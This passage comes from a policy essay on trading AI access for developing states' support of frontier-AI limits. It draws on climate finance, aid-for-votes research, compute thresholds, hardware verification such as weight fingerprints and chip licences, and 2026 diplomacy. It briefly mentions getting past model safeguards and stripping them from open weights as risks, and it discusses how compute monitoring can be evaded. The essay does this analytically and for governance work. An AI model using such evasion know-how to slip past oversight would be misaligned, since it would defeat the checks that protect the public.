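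In 2021 the Glasgow climate conference recorded its "deep regret" that rich countries had missed the goal. At the conference, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked for $1 trillion in climate finance, and India got the final text's call for a "phase-out" of coal power changed to a "phase-down". In 2024 rich countries offered to lead in raising $300 billion a year by 2035, an offer that an Indian delegate called an "optical illusion".

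Coal supplies most of India's electricity, so India had reasons to protect it apart from the missed promise. Weak climate targets therefore can't be blamed on the broken promise alone. Nobody has measured how much the delay reduced trust, but it gave governments that wanted to do less a respectable reason, and arguing about past payments took up time in talks about future limits.

Many developing countries responded by promising one cut in emissions whatever happens and a deeper one if they receive foreign money. Under an AI agreement, a country could similarly admit inspectors immediately and accept a stricter limit on its data centres once the promised electricity supply or money arrived. It would lose less if the promise were broken, so it could join with a lower p. But if the rich countries didn't pay, the stricter limit would not take effect, which is more dangerous for catastrophic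 AI than for a gradual reduction in emissions.

### Do linked offers produce agreements?

These five cases differ in too many ways to show how much the payments mattered. Political scientists have tried to measure this by studying issue linkage, in which negotiators settle two subjects as a package, as they would in an access bargain.

Most research on treaties includes only talks that succeeded. Even if every successful treaty contained a trade deal, we wouldn't know whether trade deals help, because the failed talks might have included them too. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, therefore collected data on failed negotiations for European military alliances and combined them with an existing database of alliances that states formed.

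Poast then used matching, which compares negotiations in which someone offered a trade deal with otherwise similar ones in which nobody did. From 1860 to 1945, an offer of trade made agreement substantially more likely, by 36 percentage points according to Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*.

That is a very large effect, but trade offers had no positive effect on alliance talks between 1815 and 1859. Matching also accounts only for differences that a researcher can measure. A government may offer trade because it privately senses that the other side is close to agreeing. The estimate would then overstate the effect of the offer, since the alliance would have formed anyway.

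Alliance talks also involved only a few countries, each of which cared a great deal about who would fight beside it. Staying out of an alliance meant losing its protection, but a state that rejects an AI limit still benefits from the safety that others provide by accepting it. The finding supports linking benefits to limits in talks with a country such as India, which wants something specific and whose participation matters. It is much weaker evidence that linking would win over a hundred governments at once.

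### What aid buys at the United Nations

Developing states could also support a limit with their votes, and there is better evidence on what votes cost. Ten of the fifteen seats on the UN Security Council rotate among countries that serve for two years and cannot stand again immediately. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) uses this rule to study American aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001, comparing each country's aid while it had a seat with its aid in other years.

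A seat on the UN Security Council raised American aid by 59 per cent on average. The typical country in the data received about $26 million a year, in 1996 dollars, so the increase was worth roughly $16 million. UN development aid rose by 8 per cent. Most of that increase seems to have come through UNICEF, the UN children's agency, over which the United States has long had great influence.

Aid could rise for innocent reasons. A seat might draw attention to a poor country's needs, or a country that was becoming more important might win both a seat and more aid. Kuziemko and Werker tested these explanations in two ways:

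- They sorted years by how often the *New York Times* mentioned the Security Council. In the quietest years, members got essentially no extra American aid. In the busiest, they got almost 170 per cent more. Countries campaign for seats years ahead and cannot foresee a war, so the timing was largely luck.
- They followed aid before, during and after each term. It was normal in the year before the election, rose in the year of the election, and was essentially back to its old level within two years of the country leaving.

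This is strong evidence that the United States paid more when votes were worth more. When Kuziemko and Werker also accounted for income per person, which meant dropping over a quarter of the data, the effect in the busiest years fell to about 110 per cent but remained significant. However, they measured aid rather than votes, so the United States may have paid some countries that would have voted with it without the aid.

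Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele (2008), in *Does US aid buy UN general assembly votes?*, studied whether different kinds of US aid changed how countries voted, using data on 143 countries from 1973 to 2002. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether aid changed votes, perhaps because they added every kind of aid together. For each country and year, Dreher and colleagues calculated how often the country voted the same way as the United States, counting a shared abstention or absence as agreement.

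Dreher and colleagues expected governments to give the most support in return for the aid they could use most freely. General budget support goes straight into a government's budget, while project aid pays for a particular road or clinic. Grants, unlike loans, need no repayment. As expected, budget support and grants were the main kinds of American aid that won votes. The study found no comparable pattern for the other large Western donors and Japan.

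This is inconvenient for an access bargain, because the safest forms of AI access give the recipient the least freedom. A monitored model on an American company's servers resembles tied aid, which the recipient has to spend on the donor's goods. Dreher and colleagues cite an estimate that tying cuts the value of aid to the recipient by 13 to 23 per cent. If frontier states want votes, cash may be a cheaper way to get them than AI access.

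A vote in the General Assembly secures little, though, because most of its resolutions are not binding. A government can vote for a resolution on AI limits and then approve a data centre that will break them. Frontier states would need a more durable commitment from any country whose territory matters to the limits.

### Whether bought support lasts

Kuziemko and Werker's results should worry recipients more than donors. American aid fell when a country left the Security Council, because its vote was no longer valuable. A government deciding whether to sign an AI limit might expect the same treatment after it signs, particularly if, like Malawi, it has little to offer except its signature. Such a government would be sensible to ask for payment in advance, or for a fund whose budget the donors cannot quietly cut.

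None of this research follows recipients after the payments stop, so it doesn't show whether they changed their votes back. Poast's dissertation comes closest to testing whether linked agreements last. It examines buffer states, which make risky allies and lie between two countries that have recently fought each other. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer invasions and occupations than those whose alliances did not. Their allies also broke the terms for their own advantage less often.

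The dissertation concludes that linkage should therefore be useful "in nearly any context". That claim is too broad for evidence from such unusual countries, but the evidence does fit the case for regular deliveries, since trade under an alliance continues for years and either side can stop it.

Support for the Montreal Protocol also lasted partly because factory owners who had replaced their old production lines no longer wanted to return to CFCs. Switching back would have cost them money, even if the fund had closed. Subscriptions to a frontier model have the opposite effect, since users who depend on one version want the next. An AI bargain would be closer to the Montreal model if it paid for tools that met a country's needs well enough that the country had little use for systems above the line.

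## Whether useful AI can be shared without the dangerous part

Paying for AI tools that leave a country with little need for systems above the limit works only if suppliers can provide those tools without the dangerous capabilities. Nuclear suppliers could mostly do this because reactor fuel differs physically from bomb material in ways inspectors can measure.

### What an inspector can measure

Uranium containing less than 20 per cent uranium-235 has no practical use in a bomb, and most reactor fuel contains less than 5. An inspector can check a sealed cylinder by holding a detector against it, because uranium-235 gives off gamma rays of a known energy. Uranium also can't be copied. Whatever enters a plant has to leave as product or waste, or still be there, so a shortfall suggests that someone has diverted material. Governments argued over who could own enrichment plants, but they agreed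 that 90 per cent enriched uranium could make a bomb.

Developers cannot reliably remove the virology that helps make pathogens while keeping what helps make vaccines, because both draw on much of the same knowledge. Inspectors can identify nuclear material by its gamma rays, but evaluators have to test an AI model to learn what it can do, and tests are better at proving that a dangerous capability exists than that it doesn't. Whoever holds the weights can also train the model further and add abilities that the tests never covered. Copying the weights leaves the originals in place, so nothing goes missing to reveal that a copy was made.

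Training compute is the closest thing AI has to a uranium enrichment level, because it is a number that inspectors can estimate. But it measures the work that went into a system, not what the system can do. Training methods become several times more efficient every year, so the same amount of compute produces increasingly capable systems.

### What the giver can take back

No clean line separates useful AI from dangerous AI, so a lot depends on what happens after states share it. The table ranks six things that frontier states could share, starting with the safest. The ranking is a judgement based on how easily the giver can take each one back and how much harm it could do.

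| What is shared | What the giver can recall | How someone could turn it to danger | What happens if the recipient leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Future payments | Buying chips or hiring engineers | Payments stop, but it keeps what it bought |
| Narrow applications | Updates, but not installed copies | Hard for most tools, easier for some in biology | It keeps a tool that slowly goes out of date |
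| Structured access | The whole service, within minutes | Getting past the safeguards | It loses the service but keeps the answers |
| Hosted compute | All of it, if the machines are abroad | Training or running a forbidden model | It loses the machines but keeps any model it downloaded |
| Exported chips | Nothing, without built-in controls | The same, with nobody watching | It keeps the chips |
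| Open weights | Nothing | Removing safeguards or training the model further | It loses nothing |

Money is the safest form of help to offer, even though a donor can't recover what a government has already spent. A government with more cash still has to find someone willing to sell it chips, and export controls still apply to the sale.

Most narrow AI applications carry little catastrophic risk. An app that recognises diseased cassava leaves won't help anyone attack a power grid. But a small model that designs viruses could be more dangerous than a general chatbot, so donors should assess models by what they do rather than by their size.

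Structured access is the easiest of the six to withdraw. It ranks third because the model behind the service may be very capable and safeguards sometimes fail. A country that loses the service also keeps everything the model has already written for it, including software, and could use saved answers to train its own model.

Structured access to the best models is expensive too. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens (words or word fragments) and $40 per million output tokens for its strongest generally available model, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. At those prices, the month of moderate use that cost $18 with a leading model in early 2025 would cost $48, or about a quarter of monthly income per person in India on the same income figures. The abilities of older models have become much cheaper, but a promise of access to the best models would need a subsidy.

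With hosted compute, the location of the machines matters most. If the cluster is outside the recipient's country, its operator can cut off a user the same day. If it is on the recipient's own soil, the government could seize it, and the donor would in effect have exported the chips. But relying on machines abroad is also risky. Stauffacher describes how strikes on data centres in the Gulf during the hostilities of June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict.

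In the earlier example, a state would leave the bargain if it could keep more than 60 per cent of its gains from the bargain after leaving. A state with only structured access or hosted compute would usually keep much less. A state with exported chips would keep nearly everything at first. Open weights differ because states that never joined have them too.

Frontier states could give countries harmless AI tools permanently and provide risky resources, such as computing clusters, only through a service they can cut off. If a country left the agreement, its engineers would lose access to the cluster, but its farmers would keep their advice tool. This would also answer much of the objection that ordinary people should not suffer for their government's decision.

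### A shared cluster that outgrows its limit

Suppose frontier states build a shared cluster of 10,000 AI chips for a group of African countries, under a treaty that forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP. At the 2025 price used earlier, the chips cost about $310 million. Each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

1. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second.
2. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so a 90-day run takes about 3.1 × 10^25 operations, less than a third of the limit.
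3. Algorithms then improve. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that the same number of operations goes about six times as far each year.
4. A year later, the same 90-day run is worth about 1.9 × 10^26 operations in first-year terms, which is above the line. After two years it is worth 1.1 × 10^27.

Nobody has broken the treaty. The run still takes 3.1 × 10^25 operations, so an inspector who counts operations would approve it every year.

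The sixfold figure is uncertain. Scher and colleagues used an estimate of threefold, and Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, suggest a still lower number. They trained small models with different combinations of the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Over the whole period, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain is about 44 times in six years, or 1.9 times a year.

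| Efficiency gain per year | What the 90-day run is worth after one year | After two years | Time until it matches a first-year run of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 1.9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 8 months |
| 3 times | 9.3 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^26 | 13 months |
| 1.9 times | 5.9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 22 months |

The rate in the bottom row is probably too slow for a cluster of this size. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many new methods do little for small training runs and much more for large ones, and a 90-day run on this cluster would be about three million times as large as the runs Patel and Han tested. For the same reason, the cluster might gain less than the largest developers do. Even at the slowest rate, the cluster would match the old limit in under two years, well before the first review under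 a treaty reviewed every five years.

Chips alone wouldn't get the recipients that far. They would also need better methods and, if Patel and Han are right, above all better data. Frontier developers keep their best data private, but all the gains in that experiment came from recipes and datasets that anyone could download.

The cluster could also reach the limit without better algorithms by running for about 290 days at 4 × 10^18 operations a second. To prevent this, its operator would have to notice when a user saved a half-trained model and resumed training it under a new job.

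### Frontier models below the line

Stauffacher's proposed threshold range of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP would leave out most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of them took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier, and that some took considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

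McCandlish said that relying only on the 10^26 threshold had already left one incident, involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, outside the rules. Anthropic called that threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's AI safety law, and since June it has recommended 10^25 for regulating large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company thinks it trains models more efficiently. Missing a model matters less under a law like SB 53, which mainly requires developers to disclose and report information, than under a treaty, which would be missing a system it was meant to prohibit.

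The shared cluster would reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. If the parties lowered the threshold enough to cover the frontier models of 2026, it would also cover the 90-day runs they had promised the recipients.

The most dangerous systems may take more than 10,000 chips to build, because the disclosure covers only "most" models and the strongest ones could have used more. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that a developer using this year's better methods could match it with 10^26. If he is right, the shared cluster would need most of a year, and methods that Anthropic has not published, to match Fable 5. The disclosure is a bigger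 problem for Plan A, which would publish such methods and rely on monitoring large data centres. A third commenter thought that covert projects would be easier than the plan assumed, and that its pause therefore could not last as long.

The parties to an access bargain have to either let the limit loosen or cut back what they promised. If they keep the limit at 10^26, the recipients keep their 90-day runs, but the limit permits more capable systems every year. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, holding capability steady would mean lowering the limit to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The 90-day run would become illegal after eight months, and the recipients would have reason to feel cheated even though the donors had delivered every chip.

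Promising the recipients a fixed share of the ceiling would help, such as runs of up to a tenth of that year's limit. As the ceiling fell, everyone's permitted runs would shrink in the same proportion. The recipients would not lose much, because each smaller run would produce a model as capable as before, and the cluster could complete six times as many runs in a year. They would get more AI at a level that counts as safe under the treaty, instead of the same amount of increasingly capable AI.

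### Measuring something other than compute

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers set limits partly by pretraining loss. A new model first learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Developers would stop at an agreed loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to go further. A treaty could use such a limit to capture progress from better algorithms and data, which reduce the loss even if the compute stays the same.

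In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures in response and welcomed work on shared measures, but he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a developer could keep its loss steady and still make its model much more capable.

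Comparing models from different countries would be difficult too. Patel and Han could not use loss on a fixed text to compare models trained on different data, so they gave the models multiple-choice questions. A treaty covering developers in Shanghai, Paris and Bangalore would have the same problem.

Direct tests of dangerous capabilities come closest to measuring what the parties care about, but they usually cannot be run until a system has been trained. A low compute threshold is still useful for deciding which models to test. For example, an inspector could examine any model trained with more than 10^24 operations, and the parties would use the results to decide whether anyone may keep it. This would be slower and more intrusive than counting chips.

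### One model in two versions

One way companies already separate useful from dangerous AI is by controlling who may ask for what. In November 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is only for vetted users. Both contain the dangerous knowledge, but Fable has safeguards that look for risky requests in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. In most applications, these safeguards pass flagged requests to an older, less capable model.

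Restricting the dangerous part seems to leave most of the useful part intact. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3. The loss is larger in the restricted fields. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its general models block most cybersecurity work, including work by defenders. An engineer checking a Kenyan water company's software for weaknesses might therefore get a weaker model's answer unless the company had passed vetting.

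Anthropic's vetting programme has three tiers. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), users in the higher tiers face fewer blocks but must meet stricter identity and security requirements. Individual researchers can apply for the lowest tier, which covers defensive work, but only organisations can get access for simulated attacks. These conditions all concern how people use the model, so they are the kind critics of access bargains accept most readily.

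Anthropic can offer two versions only because it keeps the weights, so this arrangement is not available to a government that wants to own its AI outright. Providers also may not keep their exclusive position for long. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that within 6 to 12 months many other companies would have models as good at cyber work as its Mythos Preview, and might release them without safeguards. If that is right, the restricted model will soon be worth much less in negotiations.

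### Who gets the restricted version

Rich countries have had most of the access so far. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, and in June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries. Anthropic did not name the countries, but Business Today (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, listed Australia, Canada and France among them, and the Free Press Journal also named Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. India is the only developing state on these lists.

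Anthropic chose the organisations in a way that favoured large ones. It looked for those where a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. No bank or power company in Malawi, a country of just over 20 million, could reach that number by serving its own population.

Malawi still benefits when a large software maker fixes its products. The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks, and every user of the repaired software is safer. This is a good way to share the benefits of a dangerous model without sharing the model itself. But Malawi gets the repairs whether or not it supports a limit, so they give it no incentive to support one.

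In mid-June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that Anthropic responded by disabling both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate. Two weeks later, the government let some "trusted" American firms use Mythos again, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). On 1 July, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that the controls on both models were ending.

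Foreign organisations had to wait longer for the restricted model. The European Union's cybersecurity agency had access to Mythos 5 by September, according to The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026). According to the Korean summary, only some vetted American organisations could use its successor, Mythos 5.1, until October. Security teams can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through the three-tier programme, and life scientists can apply for advanced access through a separate one. Anthropic lists no eligible or excluded countries in its description of the model, so a Kenyan hospital can apply but is not entitled to access.

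The June episode shows that a supplier can recall structured access completely, an ability a treaty would need if a model turned out to be dangerous.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Hosted compute would be safer if the operator could tell forbidden jobs from permitted ones. The operator can make some simple checks, such as measuring each job's size, its power use and the traffic between chips. In a large pretraining run, thousands of chips work in sync for weeks and constantly exchange data, while a service that answers users' questions is busier during the day than at night.

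Reinforcement learning can look from outside like serving customers, because the model spends much of its time producing answers for a program to grade. These measurements also don't show what a job is for, since training a vaccine model could use the same amount of power as training a pathogen model.

More ambitious checks would verify the training itself. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they are working on. The developer would log the whole run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to see whether the results matched the fingerprints. Inspectors could then confirm that a declared run had followed the rules, and a chip whose fingerprints matched no declared run would be suspicious. The scheme requires changes to the chips' built-in software and depends on inspectors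 finding a fair sample of the chips. It is much less mature than tracking the size of jobs.

Checking a chip's location is simpler. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip responds to a trusted server in Nairobi within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of Nairobi and nobody has smuggled it to Shanghai. The chip has to use a secret key that only it holds to respond. The check doesn't show what the chip is being used for.

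### Chips that need a licence

Access to exported chips would be much easier to withdraw if the chips stopped working without a current licence. The supplier would regularly issue new licence codes, and a country that left the agreement would stop receiving them. A single delivery of chips would then work more like a series of regular deliveries, which give both sides a reason to keep their promises.

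The protection this gives depends on how long each licence lasts. The shared cluster performs about 3.5 × 10^23 operations a day. If its host left the agreement just after a renewal, a 29-day licence would let the cluster complete 10^25 operations before the chips stopped, and a two-year licence would allow 2.5 × 10^26. But a hospital system would want about two years' notice before losing its computers. One solution is to give long licences to small, separate groups of chips that run approved models, and short licences to the large cluster.

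Some commercial AI chips can already prove which software they are running. Making them resist tampering by a government that can study them in its own laboratory for years is much harder. Chips already delivered would mostly lack the necessary parts, so the controls would cover only new ones.

Many governments would also refuse to run ministries or hospitals on machines that a foreign power could switch off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the chipmaker Nvidia over suspected back doors in chips it sold there. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors and argued that nobody should build kill switches into chips, partly because hackers might find them. China has its own chip industry to fall back on, so a country without one has more reason to worry about this.

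Better design could reduce the objection without removing it. A meter that only reports the size of each job gives a foreign government much less power than a switch, though it also does less to stop a country that ignores the rules. Monitoring can also be done without sending sensitive data abroad. Anthropic normally keeps Fable users' data for thirty days to watch for misuse, but it is preparing a system for businesses that will monitor data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. A treaty body could monitor a health ministry in a similar way. Kenya would also accept meters in its data centres more readily if the United States and China had to install the same ones in theirs.

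## What developing states have asked for and been offered

Many governments, including Kenya's, have already given some idea of what they want from AI agreements. In 2025 and 2026, several developing states backed stronger control of frontier AI without asking for anything in return, and the best-known offers of access did not require anyone to support a limit. These events do not fit well with the idea of an access bargain, which assumes that developing states will withhold support for limits until they are offered access and that frontier states will make that offer.

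### Development first

The Group of 77 is a UN bloc of about 130 developing countries that usually issues joint statements with China. In January 2026, when governments began preparing for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the Group of 77 (2026) wanted the discussions to come with "adequate financing, capacity-building, and technology transfer". BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that includes China and India. Its foreign ministers had made a similar request in September 2025, asking for equitable access to resources and for AI governance under the UN, according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025).

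In May the Group of 77 asked more specifically for better access to data, computing resources and foundational models, which are large general-purpose models that others can adapt. It wanted this access to be "equitable, affordable and non-discriminatory".

An access bargain has to give members something that non-members don't get, and O'Keefe thinks his whole plan depends on this power to exclude. But the Group of 77 also wanted governments to examine carefully any measure that restricts flows of technology, which would include the export controls in his plan. (China has its own reason to support that request, since the United States restricts chip sales to China.) Developing states might therefore welcome the access in such a plan but object to the controls that make membership worth having.

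The group did not oppose binding rules. In the same statement, it called voluntary approaches insufficient for systemic risks, though it mostly had bias, surveillance and manipulation in mind. Five days later, the Group of 77 asked for an "explicit development orientation" in every part of the Dialogue.

When the Dialogue met in July, the Group of 77 endorsed human oversight, transparency and accountability, and added that these principles "must be accompanied by concrete support" so that all countries could implement them. The group may have been making its agreement conditional on that support, or it may simply have been asking for help, because a government with nobody qualified to test an AI model cannot enforce a rule that requires testing. If it was asking for help, frontier states could meet much of the request by paying for compliance, as the Montreal Protocol's fund did. This would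 lower C, the cost of accepting the limit, in the joining condition p(B − A) > C − S. Training a few dozen evaluators would be much cheaper than subsidising a frontier model for a whole country, and much safer than exporting chips.

### What governments agreed on in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries, including more than 60 ministers, attended the Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave them four priorities, which IISD, a sustainable development institute, lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency.

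The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, later described four areas where governments' views were converging. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* summarises them:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Large gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills remain, so countries need sustained investment and access to technology.
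- Human rights matter at every stage of AI's life, above all the protection of children.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The first two areas both involve capacity, one of Guterres's priorities, but none of the four includes red lines. This suggests that far more delegates in Geneva were ready to discuss electricity and engineers than a red line on catastrophic risk. Developing states may still have been interested in red lines, because a list of common ground leaves out anything that a few powerful governments oppose.

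The South Centre, a research organisation set up by developing countries, made demands that would complicate a bargain further. It wanted technology transfer to be mandatory, a demand that had helped keep rich countries out of the Law of the Sea Convention. It wanted countries to treat training data as a sovereign resource and control how others collect it. It also preferred compatible national regulations to uniform ones.

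Limits on catastrophic risk have to be nearly uniform across countries, since a training run that is illegal in France but legal in Malaysia will move to Malaysia. Stauffacher's model could accommodate both positions, because it sets uniform rules only for extreme risks and leaves everything else to national governments. The South Centre's support for open-source AI is harder to accommodate. The South Centre wants to avoid dependence on any one supplier, but a supplier can enforce a limit by withdrawing access only if states depend on it.

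Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that the UN process cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China, and that technical work is more promising. In Geneva, Costa Rica suggested that countries aim for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, which could include shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and tests that work in several languages. An inspectorate would need most of these, and governments could develop them before agreeing on a limit.

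None of these statements offered support for catastrophic-risk limits in return for access, or threatened to oppose limits without it. Civil society groups also avoided such a trade, but in their case partly because they believed rich countries already owed developing states access.

### Leaders who asked for control

In September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They called for mandatory testing before companies deploy their models, independent evaluation, and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

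Five of the countries are developing states: Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Moldova and Türkiye. Kenya is the poorest of them, and no low-income country was among the first signatories. The signatories wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". They did not make their support depend on this, and the statement contained no promise of money or technology.

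The UN General Assembly opened its annual debate the next day. In his farewell address, Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). The table combines the September call with developing states' requests at the Assembly, as reported in Channel Africa's *SA calls for Africa to be involved in AI research, governance* and China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

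| State | Control of AI | Access or a say in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Signed the September call | A part for Africa in AI research and governance |
| Kenya, Kazakhstan, Moldova | Signed the September call | No wider gap in access, as the call requests |
| Türkiye | Signed the call and supported an international legal framework | No wider gap in access, as the call requests |
| Brazil | Wanted regulation of AI and large technology companies | Objected to companies bypassing the UN |
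| India | Not among the first signatories | Each country's right to build systems that suit its priorities |
| Malaysia | Not among the first signatories | A share in decisions, not just data centres |

South Africa came closest to asking governments to slow AI development. Its UN ambassador, Mxolisi Nkosi, pointed out that technology companies themselves had called for slower development because of uncontrolled models and "rogue behaviour", according to *SA calls for global guardrails on artificial intelligence at UNGA81* (Molobela, 2026). Nkosi wanted the General Assembly to commit countries to developing a global framework, and did not ask for anything in return for South Africa's support.

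South Africa's President Ramaphosa also came closest to linking limits with access. In *Statement during session on Shaping the Future for Inclusive Global Growth*, delivered at the BRICS summit in New Delhi on 13 September, he proposed that BRICS set up an international mechanism for evaluating AI independently. SAnews' *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that he wanted "progressively stronger safeguards as capability increases" together with "simultaneous investment in sovereign AI capacity" for developing economies.

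"Simultaneous" is weaker than "conditional" because South Africa did not threaten to oppose the safeguards if the investment failed to arrive. But the kind of access it wanted matters, since sovereign capacity is the hardest form of help to take back. Ramaphosa was also speaking to a group that includes China, and *Ramaphosa Backs China's Brics AI plan, warns against risks* (Patel, 2026) reports that he supported a Chinese plan for AI within BRICS. He may expect the investment to come from China rather than the United States.

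### What it cost them to sign

The September call would place very little burden on Kenya, so it does not show that developing states will support more demanding limits for nothing in return. Kenya has no company that would have to test a frontier model before release, and the proposed institution would convene governments when a threshold was crossed but would not necessarily stop anyone. C in the joining condition is therefore close to zero, and a state in that position should sign even for a small gain in safety.

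The signatures show that concern about frontier AI extends beyond rich countries, and that frontier states can probably get support for testing and incident reporting without offering anything in return. They leave open what Kenya would want in return for admitting inspectors to its data centres or supporting a ban on building more capable systems, a question no government has yet had to answer.

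India was more guarded than Kenya, and it would give up far more under a strict limit. A government that defends its right to build AI for its own priorities is unlikely to accept a training ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in exchange for model subscriptions. But India's absence from the first list of signatories is weak evidence by itself, because the call remains open and a government may have many reasons for not signing at once.

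Developing states could also be offered a part in international AI discussions in exchange for their support. France involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the G7's discussions in 2026, which covered incident sharing and AI infrastructure among other things, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Of those five, only Kenya was among the first signatories in September, so being consulted was not enough to get the other four to sign at first.

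Developing states might care more about having a vote than about being invited. Two days after the call appeared, Kenyan President William Ruto told the General Assembly that equality among states "ends at the doors of the Security Council", as allAfrica's *Equality 'Ends At the Doors of the Security Council'* (2026) reports. An AI agency whose council gave permanent seats to the same five powers would face the same complaint. Malaysia's foreign minister objected to the Global South becoming "a destination for data centres while decisions about AI are made elsewhere". Inspectors would need to enter those data centres, so Malaysia's support could matter more to the frontier states than the votes of several countries that have no data centres.

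In May the Group of 77 was blunter about being left out than about money, calling any approach that excludes most of the world's people "neither sustainable nor acceptable". This was the closest it came to saying that it would withhold support, and the condition it set was participation. A US–Chinese deal with generous subsidies but no role for other countries might therefore still meet resistance.

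The narrower group that met in Paris on 9 November had no developing state among its first signatories. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models for risks including loss of control, and a public collection of evaluation results that any country could use. Kenya and South Africa may not have been asked to sign in time. But if the rules are written in meetings like this one, the two countries will have helped call for a system that other governments design.

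### New Delhi and the fund that was still a proposal

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was the first large AI summit held in a developing country. Eighty-six countries, including the United States and China, initially signed its declaration calling for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. According to The Star's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), the declaration contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI and relied on voluntary initiatives.

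Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala endorsed the New Delhi Declaration later, bringing the total to 91 countries and international organisations, according to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration*. The initiatives included workforce development and a Trusted AI Commons for sharing tools and methods. Because they are voluntary, they do not entitle any country to money or services, and signatories did not have to accept any limit in return.

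More than four times as many countries endorsed this declaration as signed the call for control in September. The comparison is rough, since India had a summit in which to gather support, but many countries will evidently endorse an agreement that offers them a little and requires nothing of them.

Guterres asked for $3 billion for a proposed UN Global Fund for AI, which would help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing power. The fund still did not exist in July 2026, when the South Centre was calling for its creation and the Group of 77 was asking governments to put voluntary financing options into operation. Relying on voluntary financing is a concern because the IAEA funds technical cooperation the same way, which has long frustrated developing states.

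If donors provided the $3 billion and divided it equally among 130 countries, each would get about $23 million. At the 2025 price used earlier, this would buy roughly 740 advanced AI chips if none of it went to buildings or electricity. Those chips could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days, so even this modest fund could give 130 governments enough hardware to reach the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose.

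Donors would never spend the money that way, since most of these countries need engineers and reliable power first. But clusters of the size in this calculation would need monitoring under the draft by Scher and colleagues, so a fund that bought hundreds of chips for a country without requiring inspections would create another unmonitored site. Donors could easily write the requirement into each grant, but adding it after the chips had arrived would be much harder.

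### American and Chinese offers

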